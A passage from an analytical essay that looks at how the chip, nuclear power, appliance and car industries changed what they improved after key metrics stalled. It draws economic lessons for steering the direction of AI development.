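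Even single cores kept improving. The National Research Council put growth in single-processor performance at about a hundredfold per decade before 2004 and forecast only a doubling per decade afterwards, but its chart measured performance by clock speed. Performance on test programs slowed less. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites gains on one standard set of 52 per cent a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22 per cent a year after that, still about sevenfold per decade. Rupp attributes the later gains mainly to better compilers, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip.

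Chips designed for video games gained much more. A graphics processing unit (GPU) works out the colours of millions of pixels, and it can do many of them at once because they don't depend on each other. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Nvidia GPU, the P100, with an Intel server processor:

| | Intel Xeon E5-2690v4 | Nvidia P100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (GHz) | 2.6 to 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
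| Data moved to and from memory (gigabytes per second) | 76.8 | 732 |
| Wait for data from the nearest memory (cycles) | 5 to 12 | 80 |

Multiplying clock speed by the number of parallel calculations gives a maximum of 98 billion calculations a second for the Intel chip and 3.9 trillion for the Nvidia chip. The Nvidia chip can therefore do about 40 times as many, despite its slower clock. However, its long waits for data make it a poor choice for work that is hard to predict or divide.

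Neural networks run well on GPUs because most of their computation consists of multiplications that can be done at the same time. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the previous year's winner. Today's large language models run on successors of those GPUs and on similar chips.

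Gamers were already paying for GPUs when Intel ran into its heat problem, so that problem did not create them. But it gave researchers who needed more computing power another reason to learn parallel programming, because they could no longer just wait for faster ordinary processors. Whether the chip industry redirected its work depends on the measure. It permanently gave up on raising clock speeds, but it kept pursuing more computing power by another method, which later made far more general AI possible.

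Even the heat limit turned out to be flexible. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can use 1,000 watts, nearly eight times the limit Fuller and Millett gave for air cooling. It is far larger than a Pentium 4, and data centres can give it bulky heat sinks, powerful fans or liquid cooling. The old limit seems to have depended partly on what people would pay for and tolerate in a desktop computer.

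### When is a specialised chip worth building?

Slower progress in general processors also made specialised chips more attractive. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue that this is splitting computing into a fast lane of applications with their own chips and a slow lane of applications stuck on general processors.

Electric motors also went from general-purpose to specialized. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income, while Hamilton-Beach sold a general-purpose home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. If general-purpose motors had improved as quickly as processors later did, people might still be moving one from the sewing machine to the mixer. Motors improved more slowly, and manufacturers now build a different one into each appliance.

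For chips, the 2018 working paper turns this into a break-even calculation. A specialised chip starts out faster but costs more, because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. For the same money, a buyer could get a series of general chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip is worth buying if it does more computing in total over the period that the series would last. The speed advantage it needs is:

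speed advantage = (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Here r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement in general chips, and T is the number of years the series lasts. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a specialised chip costs $30 million to design, that any chip costs $50 to make, and that people replace a general chip every four years. They also assume that design and other fixed costs add $50 to each general chip.

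Suppose a company makes 167,000 specialised chips. Each costs $230, made up of $50 for manufacturing and $180 for its share of the design. The same money would buy 2.3 general chips at $100 each, which would last about nine years. From 2000 to 2004, general chips improved by 48 per cent a year for the same money. At that rate, general chips that start at a tenth of the specialised chip's speed catch up in six years and are nearly four times as fast by the end of the nine. The specialised chip therefore has to start out ten times as fast just to break even. From 2008 to 2013, general chips improved by only 8 per cent a year, so an advantage of about 1.5 times would have been enough.

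The same formula gives the number of chips a company must make for a given speed advantage to pay off:

| Speed advantage | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The numbers in the last column are probably too low. The formula assumes that buyers keep a specialised chip for as long as the series of general chips would last. For a company that makes only 27,000 chips, that is 46 years, and nobody keeps a chip that long. Rewriting software raises the numbers further, adding about $1 million for a 100,000-line program at Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, though. The more slowly general chips improve, the longer a specialised chip keeps its lead and the more likely it is to pay for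 itself.

They also expect the move to specialised chips to reinforce itself. As buyers leave general chips, less money is available to improve them, so they improve more slowly and more buyers leave. The cost of a leading chip factory had been rising by 11 per cent a year, while the chip market grew by about 5 per cent. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2016.

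AI has closely followed the fast-lane part of this argument. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double its data-centre capacity. It designed its own chip instead, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which could run only neural networks. Experts estimated the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars, and Google claimed a gain equivalent to seven years of normal progress in chips. Google now trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have designed AI chips too. Nvidia's GPUs have also become more specialised. Since 2017 its data-centre chips have included circuits just for the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on, and newer ones can use less precise numbers to do more of it at once.

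Specialised designs may not keep producing gains like these. Course slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019) on the "accelerator wall" attribute almost all of the true gains in specialised chips to better transistors. Once engineers have found a good design for a task, further improvement depends mostly on smaller transistors, which general processors also need.

So far, specialised chips have helped make AI more general. A language model uses much the same arithmetic to draft a contract as to write a program, so a chip that does little except that arithmetic can run a model with a wide range of abilities. A company that builds a specialised AI model faces a break-even problem similar to a chip designer's, and general models are still improving quickly.

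## Why did nuclear power stop expanding in much of the West?

Nuclear power stalled when electric utilities stopped buying reactors, whereas manufacturers went on selling airliners and processors after a measure of their performance levelled off. American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 13 in total from 1975 to 1978, and none for the rest of the century. The table adds up yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Its last column counts full-power licences, which allowed finished reactors to run commercially, so it roughly shows completions.

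| United States | Orders | Construction permits | Cancellations | Full-power licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–59 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1960s | 88 | 62 | 0 | 21 |
| 1970s | 156 | 107 | 59 | 58 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 61 | 47 |
| 1990s | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 259 | 177 | 124 | 132 |

Utilities cancelled nearly half of the reactors they ordered. The number in operation still rose until 1990, when it reached 112, because utilities were finishing old orders. That number therefore reflected the industry's collapse about fifteen years late.

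Orders for new US reactors collapsed four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979, and 53 of the 124 cancellations came before that year. Many people still blame the accident for the end of nuclear expansion, because it alarmed the public and led to stricter rules, although it injured nobody. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Ted Nordhaus writes that the costs of unfinished plants then soared and that the country stopped building them as a result. The dates of the orders and cancellations do not fit this account very well. Hultman and Koomey (2013) make the same objection, putting the share of early cancellations at 40 per cent.

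### Why utilities stopped ordering

Utilities order power stations based on how much electricity they expect to sell a decade later. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that American electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth slowed to about 3 per cent a year.

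Suppose a utility with 10 gigawatts of power stations was planning ten years ahead. If demand grew 7 per cent a year, it would need nearly 20 gigawatts. If demand grew 3 per cent a year, it would need 13.4. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, so a utility that planned for 7 per cent and got 3 would have ordered about six reactors too many. Something like this happened across the country. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than customers need at the busiest time. Their actual margin jumped to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, and it stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984.

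Inflation added to the problem. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, explains that utilities had kept their prices steady for years. When rising costs forced them to ask state regulators for increases, the regulators began to scrutinize the utilities' spending on nuclear plants.

The other explanations fit the timing of the collapse less well. Cheap fossil fuel cannot have caused it, because coal was at its highest price ever in real terms and price controls had made natural gas scarce. Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

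Public opposition had begun by the early 1960s, when local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) recounts. In 1971, a court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant forced the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, to revise its rules, which affected 88 reactors. But utilities ordered another 80 reactors in the next two years, so protests and lawsuits had not yet deterred them.

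Cheap gas does more to explain why orders did not come back. Davis describes a revival that began in September 2007, when the regulator received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades. Gas prices were at a record high, Congress had approved subsidies, and many expected a limit on carbon emissions. Applications for 24 reactors arrived within about a year. Then gas prices fell sharply, recession slowed demand, and the carbon bill stalled, all before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Utilities began building only four of the reactors, and abandoned two of those in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

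Investors had also come to bear more of the risk that a project would fail. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers. Koomey and Hultman quote Peter Bradford, a former nuclear regulator, who argued that competition made investors pay for cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to customers.

### Why unfinished reactors became so expensive

Weak demand does not explain why reactors that utilities had already ordered became so expensive. Davis reports that the average construction time rose from about 5 years for reactors ordered in the 1950s to 14 years for those ordered in the 1970s.

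One reason is that the rules changed during construction. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke (2026) cites the analyst Charles Komanoff's count of the regulator's guides to acceptable design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. Pielke also cites *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which found that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

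That comparison uses overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were finished instantly, with no interest to pay. Delay makes the total cost much larger. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for plants begun a decade later. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would therefore have cost about $1.5 billion in the first period and $2.9 billion in the second. High interest rates did little to stop new orders, but they badly hurt utilities with half-built reactors.

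Eash-Gates and colleagues also traced the rise in overnight cost. They compared 61 cost items for the same standard design, the Westinghouse four-loop reactor, in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs caused 72 per cent of the increase. These cover engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the materials and labour that go into the plant itself.

The same study also covers the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by about 40 per cent, and the amount of concrete by about 50 per cent. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Construction productivity also fell elsewhere in the economy, but it fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction. Interviews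 with workers suggest that bad management caused much of the decline. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, and in a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 per cent of the lost time.

After 1987 the design changed too. Westinghouse's AP1000 cools itself by natural air flow in an emergency, without relying on operators to act. This requires a gap between the steel shell and the concrete, so each layer has to support itself. The steel shell became five times as thick, which was the largest cause of the later increase.

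It is hard to say how much of the increase safety rules caused. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the rise in the containment building's direct costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. The full effect of safety rules is probably larger, since safety was also one of the aims of the redesign. But the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so the estimate may not hold for the rest of the plant.

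American reactors became more expensive as the country gained experience building them. Across 107 plants, each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity was associated with a 115 per cent rise in cost per kilowatt. Costs rose within each of the four most widely built designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

After Three Mile Island, opponents could stop even a finished plant. In 1989 New York's governor and the Long Island Lighting Company closed the Shoreham plant because of fears that residents could not escape in an emergency. The table lists Shoreham as completed because it received a full-power licence two months before it shut down, but it never sold any electricity.

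### Does regulation explain the differences between countries?

If regulation alone made reactors expensive, countries with stricter rules should have had higher costs. Lovering and colleagues collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that the United States was an outlier, while most other countries had milder increases and South Korean costs fell. It concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

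Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, reject that study's method and conclusion. They object that overnight costs exclude the cost of delay, and that the French data leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. Adding this and the interest would raise the French total from €73 billion to €106 billion. They consider the falling costs of early American reactors a poor guide to later ones, because the early reactors were so much smaller. In the modern era, costs fell only in South Korea, and those figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited.

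The objection about interest matters to anyone deciding whether to invest in a reactor. It matters less for explaining why building became harder, because overnight cost excludes interest. The objection about South Korea is more serious, because the claim that costs need not rise depends heavily on that country. Eash-Gates and colleagues also note that hardly any independently verified cost data exist for China, Japan and South Korea.

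The table gives overnight costs in dollars per kilowatt. The French figures are from Davis and the others from Pielke. They may not all use the same year's dollars, so the trend within each row is more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly 11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| France | 1,000 (1970s) | 2,300 (1990s) |
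| Japan, without its first demonstration reactors | 1,300 to 2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | 2,200 to 5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about 3,500 (begun 1972) | 1,762 to 2,061 (begun 2008 to 2013) |
| China | about 5,180 (begun 1987) | about 1,300 (most recent) |

The 1973 oil crisis helped end the American nuclear boom, but France responded to it by building reactors. Its state utility built one 900-megawatt design repeatedly, usually in 65 to 90 months. French costs still more than doubled, even though France had no accident like Three Mile Island. Arnulf Grubler, one of the three critics, blames increasing complexity, since each new generation of reactors was larger and had more safety systems.

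South Korea settled on a standard design in 1984, and a single company built it repeatedly. China began with imported French technology and gradually replaced foreign parts with Chinese ones, which cost about half as much. American utilities, by contrast, bought dozens of designs from four competing suppliers, so the builders of one plant learned little that helped with the next.

Regulation explains only part of these differences. Changing the rules halfway through construction clearly made American reactors more expensive, and the increase was larger because almost every plant was different. Pielke's description of the rise in American costs as a policy choice is fair for the rule changes, but safety policy did not determine how many companies sold reactors or how many utilities bought them.

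### When fear of harm overcomes an incentive

Jeffrey Heninger wrote the AI Impacts case study for a project on "resisted technological temptations", cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The project has also covered geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

Heninger compares how four countries have treated nuclear power. France embraced it. The United States kept its reactors but made new ones too expensive. Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima. He cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from avoided waste and accident risk was about $0.2 billion a year. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987,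 after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011.

Heninger assumes that better regulation could make nuclear power in the United States $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Switching a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. But he finds almost no direct saving compared with natural gas, which largely replaced coal in the United States after 2010. American utilities may therefore have had little financial reason to build nuclear plants, especially in the decade after 1974, when they already had too many power stations. Germany is a better example of a country rejecting nuclear power despite a financial incentive to keep it, because it gave up working reactors that were cheap to run.

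Rick Korzekwa draws wider lessons in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). He thinks social norms can hold back a valuable technology, particularly when enforceable rules support them. Regulators are cautious partly because the public blames them for accidents but gives them little credit for benefits. Opponents can cite a memorable accident for decades. When companies build less, they learn less, so the technology stays expensive and fewer people want it.

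Korzekwa bases the last of these lessons on *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017), which found that costs in seven countries fell rapidly until about 1970 and then rose. The objection that early reactors were too small to compare with later ones applies here too, so the earlier fall in costs may not have been a trend that regulation interrupted.

Korzekwa's main doubt about comparing nuclear power with AI is that much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a utility cannot charge for. He expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create, which would give them a stronger reason to carry on. Rules on AI may also be harder to enforce. Inspectors can easily see that somebody is building a reactor, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

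### Getting more out of existing reactors

While reactor construction was collapsing, American operators learned to run their existing reactors far more of the time. A reactor's capacity factor is the electricity it produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at full output all year. The averages below come from the Energy Information Administration's yearly figures, except the 2010 figure, which comes from its later tables.

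| Period | Average capacity factor |
|---|---|
| 1973–79 | 57% |
| 1980s | 58% |
| 1990s | 74% |
| 2000–03 | 89% |
| 2010 | 91% |

In 2002 the country had eight fewer reactors than in 1990, but its reactors produced 35 per cent more electricity. The increase equalled the 1990 output of 39 average reactors.

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to fuel, so its owner has always gained from almost every extra hour of operation. That incentive therefore cannot explain why performance improved when it did. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) examines two proposed causes. The first is that utilities began selling their electricity in competitive markets, so they lost income whenever a reactor was shut down. The second is that a company that owned many reactors could share specialists and good practice between them.

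Neither change is likely to explain the whole improvement, because the average had already risen from 57 per cent in 1987 to 77 per cent in 1995, before most of the deregulation. Operators also had more experience by then. The agency's average includes reactors that were shut for years but kept their licences, including five Tennessee Valley Authority reactors that closed in 1985. Four of those five restarted between 1988 and 1995, which raised the average by a few percentage points at most.

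The nuclear industry moved from expansion to reliability, but this was only partly redirection. Boeing, by comparison, moved most of its resources from the Sonic Cruiser to a more efficient aircraft. In nuclear power, the improvement came mainly from plant operators, while the firms that designed and built plants lost much of their expertise.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, to speed up licensing. By July 2026 the NRC had produced a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Companies can now support an application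 with test data from government demonstration reactors, though they still have to show that their own design is safe. In November the NRC announced that its independent safety committee would focus on new kinds of reactor and other important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

Demand has changed as well. Jamison (2026), in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, says that large technology companies are embracing nuclear power because their data centres need so much electricity. One example is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019. In 2024 its owner announced that it would reopen the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft.

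Some of the old opposition may return too. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that governments are undermining nuclear safety rules for the sake of an AI race. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities will resist new plants if they carry the risks and get little of the economic benefit.

Nordhaus and Stein point out that reopening a plant is much easier than building one. The two reactors recently added to Georgia's Vogtle plant cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a government report that attributes the high cost to parts that failed tests, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and a workforce with little experience after a thirty-year gap in construction. The second reactor was cheaper than the first, so builders can relearn the work, but somebody has to pay for the early, expensive plants.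 The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that utilities have become reluctant to take such large financial risks.

A government can therefore relax the rules within a year or two, but rebuilding the nuclear industry takes much longer. AI developers could probably return to general capability faster. If they turned to cheaper or more specialised models, they would still have chips and people who knew how to train large ones, and they would not need to rebuild a supply chain.

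## Can prices, standards and agreements change what an industry improves?

Airlines, chipmakers and nuclear operators all kept improving in other ways after the figure people had watched stopped growing. Economists describe such changes by treating a product as a bundle of attributes, such as a car's power, weight, fuel economy and price. Available technology limits which bundles anyone can build.

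Suppose a carmaker can build two cars for the same money. One has 100 horsepower and travels 30 miles on a gallon, and the other has 200 horsepower and travels 25. If the company switches from the first car to the second, it moves along the limit of what its technology allows. Its fuel economy falls by 17 per cent, although its engineers know as much as before. Now suppose that ten years later better engines raise both cars' fuel economy by half, to 45 and 37.5 miles per gallon. The limit itself has moved outward. A company that sold the weaker car at the start and the stronger one at the end would report a 25 per cent gain in fuel economy, half the gain its engineers had made possible.

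Research can also tilt the limit by making one attribute easier to improve while doing less for the others. Of the three changes, tilting is the closest to redirection, because it takes research and the results last. Boeing's choice between the Sonic Cruiser and the 787 began as a choice between two points on the same limit, since both designs used the same technology. Similarly, an AI company that sells a small model instead of its largest one has only moved along the limit.

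In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when something becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation, and some have since extended the idea to government rules.

### Air conditioners and water heaters

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, tested Hicks's idea on household appliances. They collected details of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues. The oldest dated from 1958 and the newest from 1993. In its simplest form, their equation for the limit in a given year is:

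ln k = a + b₁ ln f + b₂ ln c

Here k is the cost of making an air conditioner, f is the power it draws, c is its cooling capacity and ln is the natural logarithm. b₁ is the percentage change in cost when the power draw rises by 1 per cent. It is negative because a machine that wastes more electricity is cheaper to build. If a falls, every model becomes cheaper and the whole limit moves. If b₁ moves closer to zero, efficiency becomes cheaper to add and the limit tilts. Newell and his colleagues let both numbers vary with time, efficiency standards and the price of energy three years earlier, since redesigning appliances takes about that long. They had no figures for production costs, so they used catalogue prices, adjusted for the cost of labour, materials and capital. This works only if profit margins stayed roughly constant.

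In 1975, cutting energy use by 10 per cent added about 4 per cent to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12 per cent to a central one and 40 per cent to a water heater. Suppose that each appliance costs $500 and uses $600 worth of energy over its life. The cut would save $60 in energy, but add $20 to the cost of the room air conditioner, $60 to the central one and $200 to the water heater. Even if the price of gas tripled, the more efficient water heater would not pay for itself.

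Newell and colleagues found no significant evidence that energy prices or standards changed how fast the whole limit moved. It still moved a long way, and they estimate in the 1998 version of the paper that new technology halved the total cost of buying and running an air conditioner and cut the cost of heating water by about a fifth.

A 10 per cent rise in the price of electricity reduced the extra cost of making a room air conditioner efficient by about a tenth. The effect was similar for central air conditioners, though the evidence is weaker, and water heaters showed no effect. The average room air conditioner became much cheaper and slightly more efficient between 1960 and 1980, but over the next ten years most of the improvement was in efficiency, and the price fell only slightly.

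Higher energy prices also led manufacturers to offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to build. For room air conditioners and water heaters, this effect became clear only after the government required energy-use labels, with a deadline of 1980. Central air conditioners had no such labels until 1988, and the effect of prices on them did not change significantly in the early 1980s, which supports the idea that labels made the difference. Buyers may need to see a quality before they will pay for it. That could be a problem for AI reliability, which is harder to label than electricity use.

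The table divides up the gains in efficiency from 1973 to 1993, or to 1988 for central air conditioners.

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to standards | 24% | none in force | 68% |
| Share that would have come anyway | 43% | 62% | −10% |

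The shares do not add up to 100 per cent because the effects interact. The negative figure means that water heaters would have become slightly less efficient without the pressure of prices and standards, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. Prices and standards leave much of the gain in air conditioners unexplained, and some of that part may have come from government research.

The figures for standards need more caution. Congress passed the law in 1987, and the analysis counts the effects of any other change between then and 1990 as effects of the standards. The averages also seem to have risen mainly because manufacturers dropped their worst models, which requires no invention.

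In these industries, outside pressure modestly changed the direction of research for some products but not its overall pace. Electricity became 24 per cent more expensive relative to manufacturing costs between 1973 and 1993. Without that increase, room air conditioners would have been about 8 per cent less efficient.

### Where the progress in cars went

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, asked how efficient American cars could have become if they had not also become heavier and more powerful. He used data on nearly every model of car and light truck sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, apart from the heaviest. Light trucks include pickups and sport utility vehicles. His basic equation is:

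ln(miles per gallon) = T + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + other features

For passenger cars, a 10 per cent reduction in weight was associated with about 4 per cent better fuel economy, and a 10 per cent reduction in horsepower with about 2.6 per cent better fuel economy. Torque, the engine's turning force, made little difference.

Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 per cent if weight and engine power had stayed at their 1980 levels. It rose by 15 per cent. His 2009 working paper put the possible gain at nearly 50 per cent, so the exact figure is uncertain, though both estimates are far above the actual gain. Engineers replaced carburettors with fuel injection, added valves and gears, and reduced friction and air resistance, but carmakers used most of the improvement for something other than saving fuel. The table gives averages for the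 models on sale, not weighted by sales.

| | Cars, 1980 | Cars, 2006 | Light trucks, 1980 | Light trucks, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 22.9 | 27.1 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Weight (pounds) | 3,042 | 3,455 | 3,877 | 4,428 |
| Horsepower | 111 | 247 | 139 | 237 |
| Estimated seconds to reach 60 mph | 13.1 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 9.7 |

Knittel's estimates allow a rough calculation of how carmakers used technical progress in passenger cars. With 2006 technology, the average 1980 car would have travelled about 36 miles on a gallon. More than doubling its horsepower lowers that by 19 per cent, the extra weight by another 5 per cent and the extra torque by 2 per cent. That leaves about 27 miles per gallon, almost exactly the real average for 2006. Most of the lost fuel economy was therefore due to higher horsepower.

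Buyers had little reason to object, because petrol was 30 per cent cheaper in 2004 than in 1980, after inflation. The federal standard for passenger cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, but did not increase after 1990. While the standard was rising, fuel economy at a given weight and power improved by 3.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.9 per cent over the whole period.

Knittel's result seems to show that pressure speeds up invention, which Newell and colleagues did not find for appliances, but the two results may be compatible. Knittel had no data on manufacturing costs and did not measure qualities such as quietness or comfort. If carmakers moved engineers from those qualities to fuel economy, his measure would show faster progress even though the engineers as a group were no more productive. He also had only 26 yearly changes in his data, and petrol was expensive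 in the same years that the standard was rising. The link with petrol prices is more robust than the link with the standard.

The standards also had a gap, because light trucks came under a separate, looser rule. Their share of sales grew from about 20 per cent in 1980 to over 51 per cent in 2004, so the standard for the average vehicle sold hardly changed after 1983.

In 2007 the government adopted a new target of 35 miles per gallon by 2020. Knittel calculated that at the usual rate of progress, and with the same mix of cars and trucks, the average would rise from 25.8 to 33.2 if vehicles stopped getting heavier and more powerful. It would reach 35.6 if carmakers also reversed a quarter of the increase in weight and power since 1980. Carmakers could therefore meet the target without faster technical progress if they used the gains to improve fuel economy instead of power.

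### When customers have had enough

Prices and standards give buyers or manufacturers a reason to want something new. An industry may also change direction because customers already have as much as they need of what it offers. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen, argues that companies listen to their most demanding customers and often improve a product faster than most people's needs grow. Eventually the product does more than ordinary customers can use, so they stop paying for further gains and choose between products on other grounds. In a typical sequence that Christensen took from a consulting firm, people first compare what products can do, then how reliable they are, then how convenient, and finally what they cost.

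One of his examples is insulin. Manufacturers had spent decades making it purer, and by 1980 they had cut its impurities to about 10 parts per million. Eli Lilly then spent close to a billion dollars on a completely pure version and charged 25 per cent more for it. Sales were disappointing because most patients were doing well on the old kind. Lilly's Danish rival Novo did better with an insulin pen, which was much easier to use than a syringe, although the insulin was no purer.

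Christensen's better-known claim is that newcomers exploit this situation with products that are worse by the old standard. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch disk drive held 10 megabytes, while the 8-inch kind held 60. Minicomputer makers had no use for the smaller drive, but it fitted in a desktop computer. It then improved until it was good enough for minicomputers too, and most makers of 8-inch drives failed.

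The main empirical criticism is that few cases follow the whole pattern. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts on each industry whether 77 examples from Christensen's work met four conditions of the theory: the established companies were steadily improving their products, had gone beyond what customers needed, were capable of responding to the newcomer, and suffered because they did not respond. Only seven examples met all four.

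This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theory to predict which companies will fail. It matters less here, because an industry can change direction whether or not its leading companies survive. Customers may also have had more performance than they needed even in cases that fail the test. The harder problem is recognising in advance when customers will have more than they need. Intel's customers still wanted faster computers when clock speeds levelled off, and new software often uses capacity that had seemed excessive.

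### Why research stays on an established path

Even if customers would welcome a change, research may continue in the old direction because more people already use the old technology. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) sets out a general theory of this, in which two forces decide where inventors put their effort. The first, which is close to Hicks's idea, is that inventions are more profitable when they help to produce or replace something scarce and expensive. The second is market size, since an invention earns more if more people can use it. The two forces can conflict because scarce things tend to have small markets. Market size usually matters more when customers can easily substitute one thing for the other.

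Suppose companies sell $100 billion worth of an established technology each year and $10 billion worth of an alternative. An improvement that adds 1 per cent to sales is worth $1 billion in the first market and $100 million in the second. A company interested only in profit would work on the alternative only if the same research budget could improve it ten times as fast. Otherwise it improves the established technology, which then wins more customers, and the incentive to improve it is even stronger the next year.

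Acemoglu and three colleagues applied this to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Researchers build on earlier discoveries, so they are often more productive in fields that have more of them. Without intervention, companies may therefore keep improving fossil fuel technology even when clean energy has more potential. But if clean energy is a close enough substitute, a government can shift research toward it with a temporary carbon tax and research subsidies. Once clean technology has caught up, companies choose it without government support. Delay makes the shift more expensive because fossil fuel technology gets further ahead.

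Some evidence for the theory comes from the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) studied patents from 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Companies with a long record in combustion engines also tended to stay with them.

General AI models have the advantages of an established technology, including large revenues and thousands of researchers who know how to improve them. If Acemoglu's theory applies, a weak government push towards an alternative might achieve almost nothing. A strong push could have lasting effects even if the government later withdrew it, provided the alternative could by then compete without help.

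### Japan's horsepower limit

Companies can also try to change direction together. The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) describes a tradition of "mutual self-restraint" among Japanese carmakers. In the mid-1970s, when the police and government were worried about street gangs racing cars and motorcycles, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association suggested that its members fit their cars with a device that cut off the fuel at 180 kilometres an hour.

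Around 1989 the carmakers went further and agreed not to advertise more than 280 metric horsepower, or 276 in American units. *EC*, an engineering newsletter, explains that road deaths had been rising again and the companies feared stricter regulation. The Autopian's *It Might Be Time for a Gentleman's Agreement* quotes a 2004 Car and Driver report that says the companies also wanted to avoid a horsepower war in a country where the top speed limit was 62 miles an hour.

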